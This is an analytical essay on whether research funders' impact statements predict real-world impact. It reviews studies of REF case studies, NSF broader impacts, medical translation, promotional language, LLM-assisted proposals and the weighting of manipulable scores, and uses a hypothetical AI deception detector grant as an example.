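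The differences between funders only partly fit the idea that co-production explains the matches. Research Impact Canada reports that projects from the Arts and Humanities Research Council most often mentioned co-production (61%) and most often had consistent stakeholders (also 61%). But 39% of projects involving science and technology facilities had consistent stakeholders, compared with 27% in the life sciences, although only 22% of the facilities projects mentioned co-production. These stakeholder figures are so far below 88% that they probably reflect a stricter standard. With 209 pairs divided among several funders, some of the differences may be due to chance.

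### Foreseen successes and successful forecasts

Research Impact Canada concluded from the 76% figure that researchers who call impact impossible to predict are wrong. In their preprint, Yaqub and colleagues claim only that research has the kind of impact its applicants envisaged "conditional on REF-inclusion", meaning among projects successful enough for a university to submit to the REF. A funder has to judge predictions before anyone knows which projects those will be.

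A study of successful projects alone can't show how often predicted impacts come about. In an invented example, a funder makes 1,000 grants, and each applicant predicts one impact. Fifty of the projects have a notable impact, and in 38 of those it is the impact the applicant predicted. A study of only the successes would find that applicants foresaw 76% of them, but only 3.8% of all the predictions came true. If 500 projects had succeeded and applicants had foreseen 380 of those successes, the study would again find 76%, although 38% of the predictions would have come true.

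The successes alone also can't show whether reviewers could have used the impact statements to choose better projects. Suppose a reviewer had sorted all 1,000 statements into convincing and unconvincing before the work began, and that among the successful projects, only the 38 whose applicants foresaw their success had convincing statements. Whether the reviewer's judgment was useful would then depend on how many of the 950 projects without notable impact also had convincing statements, as the table shows.

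| Share of the 950 unsuccessful projects with convincing statements | Success rate with a convincing statement | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| 76% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 11.2% |

A finding that applicants foresaw 76% of successes is compatible with convincing statements being useful, useless or misleading for selecting projects, depending on how many unsuccessful projects also had them. If 40% did, a funder could more than quadruple its success rate by choosing projects with convincing statements over the others. If 76% did, the statements would be useless for selection. If 90% did, projects with convincing statements would be less likely to succeed, which could happen if applicants with weak projects put more effort into describing the benefits.

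The invented success rate of 5% is plausible. Reddick and colleagues searched for the grants behind the 6,637 public case studies, using a database in which researchers report the results of their funding. At the end of 2013, the database held 82,603 grants. An automatic search linked only 1,383 case studies to grants, but a more thorough search on a random sample of 100 linked 55. If the thorough search had linked the same share of all the case studies, and each case study had relied on one grant, about 4% or 5% of the grants would have contributed to a case study.

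This figure is only a rough guide to how often research has an impact. Some case studies relied on several grants, which would raise it. Many of the grants were probably too recent to have had any impact by 2013, and universities may have left out real impacts that were hard to document. Yaqub and colleagues suggest that the REF may leave out unpredicted impacts in particular. A team that planned for a hospital to use its results knows whom to ask for evidence, but may never hear about it if strangers use its work. If the REF does miss more of the unpredicted impacts, applicants foresaw fewer than 76% of all successes.

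Reddick and colleagues also found that the grants behind case studies were larger than usual, with a median value of £320,132 compared with £98,217 for all grants. Funders can see a grant's budget without reading its impact statement, so a fair test of impact statements would measure whether they predict anything that the budget does not. However, some of the difference in grant size may reflect which grants were easiest to find, because the automatic search worked mainly by matching publications, and larger grants tend to produce more of them.

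### Promises followed to the final report

The National Science Foundation (NSF, 2022) funds most fields of basic science in the US and asks every applicant to describe the project's "broader impacts", meaning its benefits to society. These may come from the research itself or from other activities the grant supports. For example, an ecologist could meet the requirement by training students or giving talks at a museum.

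*Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology* (Watts, George and Levey, 2015) compared what applicants promised with what they later reported. The researchers had access to confidential proposals, which outsiders seldom see. They recorded whether each of 158 funded proposals from 2000 to 2010 included activities in five categories: teaching, dissemination beyond journal articles, infrastructure for research, benefits to society, and participation by underrepresented groups. They then looked for the same categories in the project's final report or its most recent annual one.

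The proposals contained 534 promises, counting each category once per project, and the reports contained 506 activities. The two counts roughly matched in most categories. Applicants reported about 12% more dissemination than they had proposed, and about 6% more infrastructure. The exception was participation by underrepresented groups, which 82 proposals promised and only 39 reports mentioned. Without that category, applicants reported slightly more than they had promised, with 467 activities against 452 promises.

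The totals of promised and reported activities can be similar even if applicants broke many of their promises, because unplanned activities can offset promised ones that never took place. Watts and colleagues found many unplanned activities in infrastructure, dissemination and benefits to society. Of the 82 promises concerning underrepresented groups, 47 had no matching activity in the report, so applicants reported keeping 43% of them.

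Watts and colleagues think that most of these applicants meant well but planned badly. The promises that failed most often were those that relied most on other people's choices. An ecologist can decide to teach a course, but can't make students from a particular group apply for a summer job. The researchers point out that many such students need to earn money in the summer or have family obligations, and that standard recruiting methods may not appeal to them.

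Some of the missing activities may have taken place but gone unreported. The NSF did not explicitly require applicants to report the results of their broader impacts until 2013, and Watts and colleagues expect that this explains many of the omissions. An annual report could also have been written before an activity planned for the end of the project. It is less clear why reporting gaps would affect activities for underrepresented groups so much more than teaching or dissemination, unless applicants especially disliked reporting failed recruitment.

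In *From intent to impact*, Woodson and Boutilier (2023) compared the public summaries of a representative sample of awards from across the NSF with the outcome reports from 2014 to 2017. They found significantly fewer broader impacts in the reports. The decline appeared across scientific fields and for most kinds of impact. Only impacts that served already advantaged groups were more common in the reports. Woodson and Boutilier do not accuse the scientists of dishonesty, and they question whether a count of impacts can capture their quality or importance.

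Their comparison may understate how many promises went unfulfilled, because public summaries leave out much of what applicants propose. In a separate set of 280 ecosystem science awards, Watts and colleagues found about two and a half times as many broader impacts in the full proposals as in the summaries. But outcome reports can also leave out activities that took place, so neither document gives a complete count.

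### Results that depend on other people

Many of the NSF's broader impacts are activities that a researcher with enough money and time can usually carry out. Most links in an alignment theory of impact instead describe what developers or governments will do with the research. Evidence from medicine is therefore more useful here, since medical researchers often promise changes that doctors, companies and health ministries would have to make.

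In *What research impacts do Australian primary health care researchers expect and achieve?* (2011), Reed, Kalucy and colleagues asked the leaders of 17 completed projects which impacts they had expected and which they had achieved. For each impact, the table shows the share of projects expecting it that reported achieving it.

| Expected impact | Share that achieved it |
|---|---|
| Developing research staff | 94% |
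| Giving organisations information for their decisions | 85% |
| Giving policymakers information | 77% |
| Influencing organisations' decisions | 73% |
| Leading to further research | 65% |
| Changing clinical practice | 58% |
| Influencing policy | 31% |
| Improving the health of the population | 10% |
| Saving costs | 0% |

Ten project leaders said they had given policymakers information, as they had expected to, but only four said they had influenced policy. Influence on organisations was much more common. In the survey, the clinics and doctors whose practice changed seem to have been mainly those that had taken part in the research, which may explain the difference. This fits the UK finding about co-production. It also makes the higher percentages less impressive, because changing practice at a partner clinic is easier than changing it across a country.

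With 17 projects, each percentage in the table is based on a handful of answers. Reed and colleagues identified 59 eligible projects, but they could reach the leaders of only 41 and received 23 replies, six of which concerned unfinished work. They also waited until the projects had ended to ask what the leaders had expected. People who know how a project turned out may forget some of the expectations that were not met, which would make the success rates too high. The rates would be too low if researchers were unaware of some uses of their work, which is also possible.

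*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 articles, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly claimed a new way to treat or prevent disease. Because these promises were already in print, the study did not depend on anyone's memory of them. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had reached a randomised trial and 19 had produced a favourable one. Five were licensed for clinical use, and doctors were using only one of those extensively. The claims in these articles had an advantage over those in a proposal, because the researchers had already obtained a promising result.

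The strongest predictor of testing in people was a connection with industry. When at least one author worked for a company, technologies reached clinical trials at about eight times the rate of the others (plausible range 3 to 19). The company may have provided money and expertise that university researchers lacked, or it may have joined only the most promising work. Unlike the UK research, this study started from promises and included those that failed, so it could show that promises with a committed partner were more likely to advance.

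More recent figures show a similar decline towards the end of the chain. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) examined 281 therapies first tested in animals at least ten years earlier. Half had reached some kind of human study and 40% a randomised trial, but only 5% had regulatory approval. As *The 5% Problem* points out, a therapy can also fail to win approval because it lacks funding or would not make enough money. Someone studying whether animal experiments are reliable has to separate those failures from scientific ones, but a funder checking a theory of impact should count both, because patients don't benefit in either case.

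Success rates are much higher when a smaller change is enough to count as impact. The review *Research impact* describes a Hong Kong survey of 205 health research projects in which between a third and a half of the project leaders claimed an effect on policy, practice or health services. Leaders who had been in contact with potential users were more likely to report wider effects. *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research* examined 29 grants and found at least some impact beyond academia for all 14 clinical projects and 9 of the 15 basic science projects. A funder told that "half of our projects had impact" therefore needs to ask how large a change counted as impact.

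The detector team could make promises of all these kinds in its proposal. It might promise to train two students and publish the code. The team can do these things itself, and the NSF results suggest that it would probably do most of them. It might also promise that a leading developer will use the detector, or that the detector will avert a serious harm. Of the impacts in the Australian survey, the first is closer to influencing policy and the second is closest to improving the health of a population. If a reviewer gives credit for the number of benefits listed, the students and the code could make up for a weak case that anyone will use the detector.

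The claim about adoption would be much more believable if a developer had already agreed to test the detector. But that agreement could also mean the grant has less counterfactual value, because a company that wants the detector enough to help build it might have paid for the work itself. The medical studies measured whether a promised use came about, but did not measure whether it would have happened without the grant. An alignment funder would need to ask the developer whether it will use the detector and whether it would have done so without the grant.

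The Alignment Project's 60 winning proposals already name expected users, so someone could check a few years later which of them had used the work. If 3.8% of the predictions came true, as in the invented example, that would be about two of the 60. If they came true as often as the Australian researchers' expectations of influencing policy, it would be about 19. Sixty grants are enough to tell those two rates apart, provided developers will confirm, at least privately, which tools they use.

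## How applicants write impact statements and what reviewers reward

A promised impact may fail to appear because the research went worse than hoped, or because the applicant never believed the promise. The final report looks the same in both cases, so researchers have asked applicants what they were thinking when they wrote their impact statements.

### What applicants admit to

For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) interviewed 50 academics in the UK and Australia. The main research funders in both countries asked applicants to describe how their work would benefit people outside universities. Many of the academics treated embellishment as a normal part of applying. One UK professor, quoted in Chubb and Watermeyer's *Impact sensationalism*, said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies". Another would not have believed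 such an impact statement but thought it would help win the money. An Australian professor said that any academic who had never bluffed or embellished to get a grant would be in trouble with their head of department.

The discomfort was greatest in theoretical and "blue skies" research, where applicants may be unable to name a single user. UK rules let these applicants use the statement to explain why they could see no route to impact, but the research councils said they expected few to need this. Applicants who did so had to trust that reviewers would not hold it against them.

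Some of the academics saw nothing dishonest in this. An Australian lecturer described it as telling a good story about how the work might fit into a bigger picture, which takes imagination but no lies. Impact statements rarely contain probabilities, so it is hard to tell where imagination becomes exaggeration. If the deception detector team wrote that developers "could use" its software, that would be true whether the chance was 3% or 60%. Small exaggerations at each link can multiply into a large one even when every sentence is true.

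Interviews with 50 people can't show how common exaggeration is among all applicants, or how large it is. Academics who resent impact requirements may also describe their own statements more cynically than they deserve. Even an exaggerated statement can name the right topic. The UK researchers who traced successful projects back to their applications found that most applicants had correctly named the topic of the later impact, though they applied in years when many academics were calling such statements fiction.

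The interviews also don't show whether exaggeration fooled anyone. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, responded to the study by saying that only a small number of proposals went too far and that expert reviewers are good at judging what is plausible. Byrne had run the system being criticized, and he offered no figures. But Chubb and Watermeyer also note that news headlines about their own paper overstated its findings.

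Gaillard's *Promising Impact*, presented in 2026, compares applications to the Dutch national research funder from before and after it made impact plans mandatory. Gaillard argues that the requirement encourages applicants to present discovery as leading predictably to benefits for society, and that this can reward systematic overpromising. Comparing the applications themselves avoids relying on what applicants choose to tell an interviewer. But even scrupulous applicants will make more promises when a form requires them, and only a comparison with results could show that the new promises were too large.

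Exaggeration distorts selection when some applicants exaggerate more than others, because the most willing to exaggerate move up in the ranking relative to the most careful. If all applicants exaggerated to the same degree, reviewers could discount every statement equally and the ranking would stay the same. How much the exaggerators gain depends on how reviewers use the statements.

### How reviewers read impact statements

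In *How to evaluate ex ante impact?*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2020) analysed the impact sections of reviews written for Science Foundation Ireland. The reviewers favoured short-term, tangible impacts, especially commercial ones. They wrote more concretely and at greater length about the activities that might lead to impact than about the outcomes. They also discussed the proposals' scientific importance at length, although the funder wanted this section to cover economic and social benefits.

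According to Ma, who wrote separately about the study, some reviewers said they could not judge long-term impact because it would depend on what the research found. This suggests that part of the preference for short-term benefits comes from reviewers commenting on what they felt able to assess. The funder's call may also have contributed, since it listed relationships with business and industry among many other kinds of impact. A preference in reviewers' comments may not carry over to their scores, so the study doesn't establish that proposals with quick commercial benefits won more often.

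In alignment, the same habit would favour the deception detector, which has a product, a user and a date, over a theoretical project on why deception might arise in much stronger models. The theoretical project might matter more if it succeeded, but a reviewer could say little about its impact beyond whether the argument sounded right. This bias may be weaker among alignment funders who hire reviewers for their interest in long-term risk than at an Irish funder with economic goals, but nobody seems to have analysed the comments of alignment funders' reviewers.

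Other reviewers appear to make little use of impact statements. In *Narrator*, Recio-Saucedo, Meadmore and Ribeiro examined 36 applications to the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) and the feedback on them, and interviewed eight people, including four members of funding committees. The impact plans varied widely in quality. Some listed only publications and conferences, while others described work with patient networks or policymakers and said when it would happen and how the team would track it. Yet the feedback on full applications dealt mostly with scientific quality and did not criticise any of the impact plans.

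Some interviewees thought this was right, and that impact plans should not influence the funding decision. Committee members said a plan should not be assessed in isolation but could help show why the research mattered. Scientists on the committees tended to look for small advances in knowledge, while patient and public representatives looked for changes in people's lives. The same plan could therefore get a different verdict depending on who spoke up. The study's sample of 36 applications across seven programmes can't show how often that happens. *Narrator* also cites other research in which NIHR reviewers did ask applicants to clarify their plans.

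Chubb and Watermeyer's interviewees disagreed in the same way. Some said impact was never the deciding factor when they assessed grants, and others said the opposite. Applicants don't know which kind of reviewer will read their proposal, and an impressive statement takes little effort to write and will help if the reviewer cares about impact. Applicants can therefore exaggerate a great deal even where most reviewers skim the section.

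### Promotional words and funding

A reviewer who skims the impact section still notices the tone of the whole proposal. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, searched the abstracts of 901,717 projects that the NIH funded between 1985 and 2020 for adjectives such as "revolutionary" that could be removed or toned down without losing information. The frequency of these adjectives rose from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words. Because the sample included only funded projects, the trend doesn't show whether the adjectives helped applications succeed.

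Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, compared how often funded and rejected proposals used 139 of these words. They had the full text of 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, plus 2,649 to the NIH and 561 to the NSF from one US university. The typical proposal contained about one promotional word in every hundred. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, each additional promotional word per hundred (29 more in a proposal of average length) went with 46% higher odds of funding, after adjusting for the applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants and other characteristics. Odds 46% higher would mean about a 20% chance of funding instead of 15%.

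The combined NIH and NSF proposals showed a similar but somewhat weaker association. A follow-up, *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, covered more than 11,000 biomedical applications to two major funders and found an increase of over 50% in the odds of funding.

Peng and colleagues found that funded projects whose proposals used more promotional words did better, the opposite of what we would expect if those words disguised weak work. An increase from one promotional word per hundred to two was associated with about one more paper and with a rise from 12 to 16 in the impact factor of the best journal the project published in. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent papers receive.) Proposals with more promotional words were also more novel, measured by how unusual the combinations of journals in their reference lists were.

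Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that promotional language helps applicants communicate the merits of new ideas. But they also found that more novel proposals were no more likely to win funding at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, so novelty alone can't explain why proposals with more promotional words won more often. Impact factor is also a weak measure of success here because it reflects which journal accepted a paper, and a scientist who is good at selling a proposal to a foundation is probably good at selling the resulting paper to a journal. Such a scientist would do well in both funding and publication even if the research were ordinary.

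The word list is also a problem because it includes not only "groundbreaking" and "incredible" but also "rigorous", "reproducible", "detailed", "international", "experienced" and "first". A team that describes its reproducible methods and international partners will score as promotional, though it may simply have more to describe. Peng and colleagues' results held when they randomly dropped up to a fifth of the words, but this check would not remove a bias that affects much of the list.

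Peng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "revolutionary" with "different". When they replaced every promotional word, about nine in ten of the NIH and NSF proposals became less positive in tone. However, a language model trained on human ratings of sentences judged the tone, and no grant reviewer read the altered proposals, so the experiment shows only that promotional words make a proposal's tone more positive. When they used both tone and promotional words to predict funding decisions, tone made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that promotional words work by creating a good impression.

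A funder could test the effect by giving some of its reviewers the original proposals and others the neutral versions. If the neutral versions scored lower, reviewers were responding to the wording. The funder could then see which set of scores better predicted results. Alignment funders could do this quickly, since the proposals are short and editing them takes minutes, but biomedical funders would get a clearer answer because they have thousands of applications.

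### The UK drops its separate impact section

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the largest funder to change its mind about impact statements, did so without such a test. The research councils it now runs introduced "Pathways to Impact" in 2009. Applicants had to attach a two-page plan for working with people outside universities and a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. UKRI's executive committee agreed to remove both in December 2019, as Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement* reported.

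In the internal memo, UKRI said that the requirement had played an important part in changing research culture, but that the information collected "does not, in the majority of cases, enable us to make better funding decisions". A requirement can improve every project without helping reviewers choose between them (see the first section).

The memo is evidence from people who had watched the system run for a decade and had no obvious reason to belittle their own requirement. However, the change was part of a drive to cut bureaucracy, which gave them another motive. "The majority of cases" also leaves open a minority in which the statements helped. If the statements changed the decision on one borderline proposal in ten, and usually for the better, they might have been worth two pages.

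Ministers gave a different reason. The UK government's *Simplified processes provide welcome boost for UK researchers* (2020) welcomed trials that would remove an "unnecessary requirement to precisely forecast" the long-term benefits of unpredictable research. A commentator in Research Professional News' *The Government wants to make applications easier* did not recognise this description of Pathways to Impact. It had asked for a plan, and applicants could describe whom they would work with, and how, without forecasting precisely. Evidence that researchers can't foresee results would therefore count much less against requiring a plan than against requiring a forecast.

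From March 2020, UKRI still assessed impact, but applicants had to cover it in their main case for support, with no increase in the page limit, according to the University of Cambridge (2020). Reviewers may have benefited from seeing impact discussed alongside the research it depends on, but an applicant short of space could now reduce it to a paragraph. Two years later, UKRI opened a consultation on the role of impact in proposals. Research Professional News reported in *Consultation follows controversial move to scrap Pathways to Impact requirement* (2022) that the consultation would lead to a new guide for applicants.

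Nobody seems to have compared projects that UKRI funded shortly before the March 2020 reform with those it funded shortly after, to see whether fewer of the later ones found users. The pandemic began in the same month, which would complicate the comparison.

### Judging the plan instead of the promise

People who wanted to keep impact statements mostly agreed that reviewers can't predict outcomes, but argued that they should assess something else. Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela (2020), in *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements*, start from how reviewers judge the science in a proposal, which is also a promise about the future. Reviewers check whether each part makes sensible use of existing knowledge and whether the parts fit together. The parts don't fit together if, for example, a proposal presents a city's problems as sociological and then offers to solve them with computer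 science.

Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela would apply the same checks to impact. A credible statement shows that the research draws on users' knowledge early, so that later stages depend on it. Suppose two versions of the detector proposal both predict that a leading developer will adopt the software. In the first, the team involves the developer only at the end, by sending it a report. In the second, the team has asked the developer's engineers how much delay they could tolerate, made that limit a design requirement, and arranged to test the detector on the developer's records. The second team may still fail, but if it carries out its plan, it will almost have to produce something the developer could use.

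By the time applicants submit a proposal, they have usually settled on the problem and how they think about it, but they can still change the methods and analysis. A user's help in defining the question is therefore better evidence of likely impact than a workshop promised for the final year.

Ma reaches a similar conclusion, with one exception. When a programme aims to produce something specific, such as a patent or a product developed with a company, reviewers can reasonably assess whether that output is feasible and what it might be worth. For exploratory research, Ma recommends that they assess the planned activities, the applicant's existing partnerships and the support available from the university. NIHR interviewees also wanted impact plans to focus on activities within the researchers' control. Times Higher Education's *Removing pathways to impact could see research lose its way*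 adds that impact sections let reviewers check whether partners had a proper part in designing the research, which they might miss if they read only the methods.

None of these writers tested whether coherent plans lead to more use, though the previous section's evidence on committed partners offers some indirect support. Ma and colleagues found that reviewers also seem more comfortable judging plans, but that doesn't mean reviewers judge them well.

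In alignment, an impact plan can raise the chance that developers hear of a detector and adopt it. It provides almost no evidence about whether the detector will work on much stronger models or prevent a harm that would otherwise have occurred. A funder that judged only plans would choose projects that somebody will use, but would still need its own view on which uses matter, like the one Open Philanthropy set out in its 2025 call for technical research.

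### Polished prose after language models

Almost all the evidence so far dates from before large language models removed most of the effort of writing well. When people had to write every sentence themselves, good prose took work and some command of the subject, so reviewers had a reason to treat it as a sign of quality.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They estimated from word patterns in the abstracts which papers had help from a language model, and scored how complex the writing was from sentence length and syllables per word. Among papers from 2023 onwards with no sign of a model's help, those with more complex writing were more likely to have been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers with signs of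 help, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication.

The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading conference in machine learning, the field closest to alignment. It also appeared for promotional language. This makes the findings of Peng and colleagues harder to rely on, because the Novo Nordisk proposals they studied date from 2015 to 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Promotional words may have been a sign of good work when scientists chose them themselves, but not once language models began to supply them. Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* (2025) reports on a study of more than 820,000 abstracts in which terms such as "unprecedented" became more common after ChatGPT's release.

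Kusumegi and colleagues could not show that language models caused the reversal. Their method misses authors who edit a model's text heavily, so the papers it flags may come disproportionately from careless authors, whose research might be weaker anyway. Reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked the papers down. The study also covered early models, whereas a 2026 model can write plainly when asked, and authors who ask will leave fewer signs of having used it.

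Traces of language models in grant writing are already becoming harder to interpret. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted 68 words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 abstracts of funded projects. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at the NSF, 27% at the NIH and 54% at UKRI. At the NSF, computer science was among the areas with the largest increases. But the rates at the NSF and UKRI have recently fallen well below their peaks, and Naser can't tell whether scientists are using models less, using better models, or avoiding these words. Such counts are also useless for judging a single application, because in a 350-word abstract the NSF increase is only from about one of these words to one and a half.

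Testing whether a language model's help wins grants requires rejected proposals as well as funded ones. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals of both kinds from two large US universities. They combined these with about 131,000 public NSF and NIH awards and estimated how much of each abstract a model had written or altered. Because they compared proposals by the same scientist, differences in ability between scientists can't explain the results. The table compares abstracts at the 75th percentile of model use with those at the 25th.

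| With more use of a language model | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance of funding | No detectable difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers in the first year or two | No detectable difference | About 5% more |
| Highly cited papers | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

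Distinctiveness here means how much an abstract differed from the projects the same agency funded the year before. To check that they weren't just measuring a model's style, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewrites were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, so the later proposals seem to have become more conventional in substance. Using the models may have led scientists towards familiar ideas, but Qian and colleagues can't rule out that scientists wrote their boldest proposals themselves and left the routine ones to a model.

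Kusumegi and colleagues found that among AI-assisted papers, the more elaborate ones did worse with reviewers. Qian and colleagues tested whether heavier use of a model was associated with success, and their results suggest that reviewers tolerate or even reward it. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because Qian and colleagues didn't test whether elaborate AI-assisted proposals did worse than plain ones. Reviewers of proposals may well be easier to impress, though, because they have no finished results to check the prose against.

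The AI-assisted proposals that the NIH funded led to slightly more papers, so the results don't suggest that AI assistance made bad projects look good. They are less reassuring for a funder that depends on rare great successes, because the extra papers were ordinary and the projects resembled what the agency had already supported. Highly cited work can take longer than two years to emerge, so this could still change.

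### More applications, and what is still hard to fake

When proposals are easier to write, funders also receive more of them. Twelve funders in six countries received 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, which summarises an article in *Nature* by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon. Most of the growth came in 2025. Rees and Wilsdon think AI explains a significant part of it, though not all. In July 2025 the NIH capped the number of applications a researcher may submit each year after some scientists sent in large numbers of them, a few possibly written with AI, according to 404 Media's *The NIH Is Capping Research Proposals Because It's Overwhelmed by AI Submissions*.

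The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its latest starter grants, 60% more than a year earlier, and will fund 373 of them, or 4.8%. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) attributes part of the increase to new rules that let in thousands of older applicants. With so few grants, panels have to choose among the strongest proposals, and reviewers agree least about those.

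The growth in AI-written applications also weakens the case for judging plans. When Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela proposed their test in 2020, an applicant had to understand a project to make its parts fit together. Rees and Wilsdon describe AI agents that can draw on a researcher's publications, a funder's criteria and past winning proposals to produce a complete application. Such an agent could describe the detector proposal's users consistently throughout, but it could not get a developer's engineers to agree to share their records. A reviewer can check that agreement with one email, and it is now better evidence of a partnership than any description.

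Rees and Wilsdon suggest that funders use AI themselves, for example to find applicants whose past work is consistent with their claims. They warn that this could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded. Kusumegi and colleagues expect a similar effect even without new tools, because reviewers who can no longer trust the prose will rely on the applicant's reputation and university.

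Asking for proof of readiness can also put poorly studied topics at a disadvantage. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine one researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, and another who proposes the same study for English. The second has data, accepted measures and early results, so a panel could reasonably call that project more feasible. If panels always choose this way, the smaller language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. Similarly, in alignment, a team that tests today's models can show a working prototype and a letter from a developer, while a team that studies how much stronger models might behave may have no system to test and no partner to ask for a letter.

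## When adding an impact statement improves selection

Suppose a funder already scores each applicant's track record and is deciding whether to score an impact statement as well. The new score will contain some information about the project's value and a lot of error. A small model with invented correlations can illustrate when adding this score improves the funder's choices.

### Two scores and a break-even point

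In the model, track record correlates at 0.5 with a project's value, the impact statement correlates at r, and the errors in the two scores are independent. The funder rescales both scores to have a standard deviation of 1 and adds them with equal weights. The covariance of the sum with value is 0.5 + r. The two scores are related only through value, so they correlate with each other at 0.5r, and the variance of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5r, or 2 + r. The combined score therefore correlates with value at

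(0.5 + r) ÷ √(2 + r).

Adding the statement helps if this figure is above 0.5, the correlation for track record alone. Setting the two equal and squaring both sides gives r² + 0.75r − 0.25 = 0, and the positive solution is r = 0.25. With equal weights, adding a statement less than half as accurate as track record makes selection worse.

If the funder supports the top 10% of applicants and scores follow a bell curve, the winners' scores average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The average value of their projects, in standard deviations above the mean of all applicants, is 1.755 times the correlation between score and value. The table gives this average for four ways of weighting the statement.

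| Statement's correlation with value | Track record alone | Equal weights | Statement weighted 30% as much as track record | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

With ideal weights, adding the statement never makes selection worse, because the funder can always give it a weight of zero and choose the same projects as before. If r is above zero, a small positive weight improves selection slightly. The ideal weight, as a fraction of track record's, is 1.5r ÷ (1 − r²), which is about 15% when r is 0.1 and 56% when r is one third. Giving the statement too much weight can make selection worse than ignoring it, which happens above 31% of track record's weight when r is 0.1.

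Funders don't know r, so the 30% column is the most useful in practice. Giving the statement 30% of the weight does slightly better than equal weights if the statement is fairly accurate, and much better if it is nearly worthless. A funder could also overweight the statement by accident. If it averages raw marks, and reviewers' marks for impact vary more than their marks for track record, impact will count for more even though the form weights them equally.

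The break-even point is lower when track record is less informative. If track record correlated with value at only 0.1, as it might among students who have published little, an equally weighted impact statement would break even with a correlation of 0.04. Adding equally predictive statements could therefore improve a funder's choices among newcomers but worsen them among professors.

In *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik prove a more general version of the point about ideal weights. Requiring test scores can't make a college worse off if it can choose any admission rule and commit to it. This holds even if students prepare in ways the college can't observe, because it could always treat applicants exactly as it would if scores were optional.

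The exceptions they discuss apply to grant funders too. Admissions officers may give test scores more weight than the college wants, or stop reading the rest of an application carefully once they have a score. Where reviewers score the whole application at once, as at the ARM Fund, a vivid theory of impact could influence them more than they intend. The proof also assumes that preparation is the only burden a test places on applicants, but a strong researcher with other offers may skip a funder that asks for a long statement.

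The assumption of independent errors is easier to check than the others. Reviewers who have just read an impressive CV may read the statement generously, and a famous laboratory may have staff who help write it. Either would make the two scores agree more than they would from the project's value alone. When r is one third, independent errors imply a correlation of 0.17 between the two scores. If the actual correlation is above 0.39, adding the statement at equal weights makes selection worse. A funder could calculate the actual correlation from old applications without waiting for project results, provided its reviewers gave the two scores separately.

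### How scoring the statement changes it

So far, r has been fixed, but applicants write differently when a score counts. The model can include this by treating the statement's score as the sum of the project's value, the applicant's persuasive skill, and noise. Suppose value contributes 1 unit of variance and noise contributes 8. If the funder doesn't score statements and nobody polishes them, persuasive skill contributes no variance, and the correlation with value is 1 ÷ √9, or one third.

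Now suppose the funder starts counting the score and applicants work on their wording. If differences in persuasive skill add 7 units of variance, the score's correlation with project value falls to 1 ÷ √16, or 0.25. At equal weights, the statement no longer improves selection. A funder that chose the top 10% on the statement alone would select applicants 1.16 standard deviations above average in persuasive skill, but their projects would be only 0.44 standard deviations above average in value.

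*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) develops the theory behind this. In its model, each person has a natural action, which they would take if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action. As the stakes rise, an observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Showing the same action to more observers can also make it less informative to the existing ones. For example, a public proposal on Manifund may reach many donors at once, so its author has more to gain from polishing it than from polishing a private application to one donor.

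In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) ask how much weight a decision-maker should give to information that people can manipulate. In their model, a person's score equals their natural action (what they would do without gaming) plus the product of their gaming ability and the weight on the score, so increasing the weight makes the score less accurate. The table applies their formulas to the case where natural actions and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. The error is the average squared gap between what applicants receive and what they merit.

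| Weight on the score | Correlation of the score with the natural action | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (the best weight to commit to) | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (where repeated adjustment settles) | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 1 (right only if nobody games the score) | 0.71 | 1.00 |

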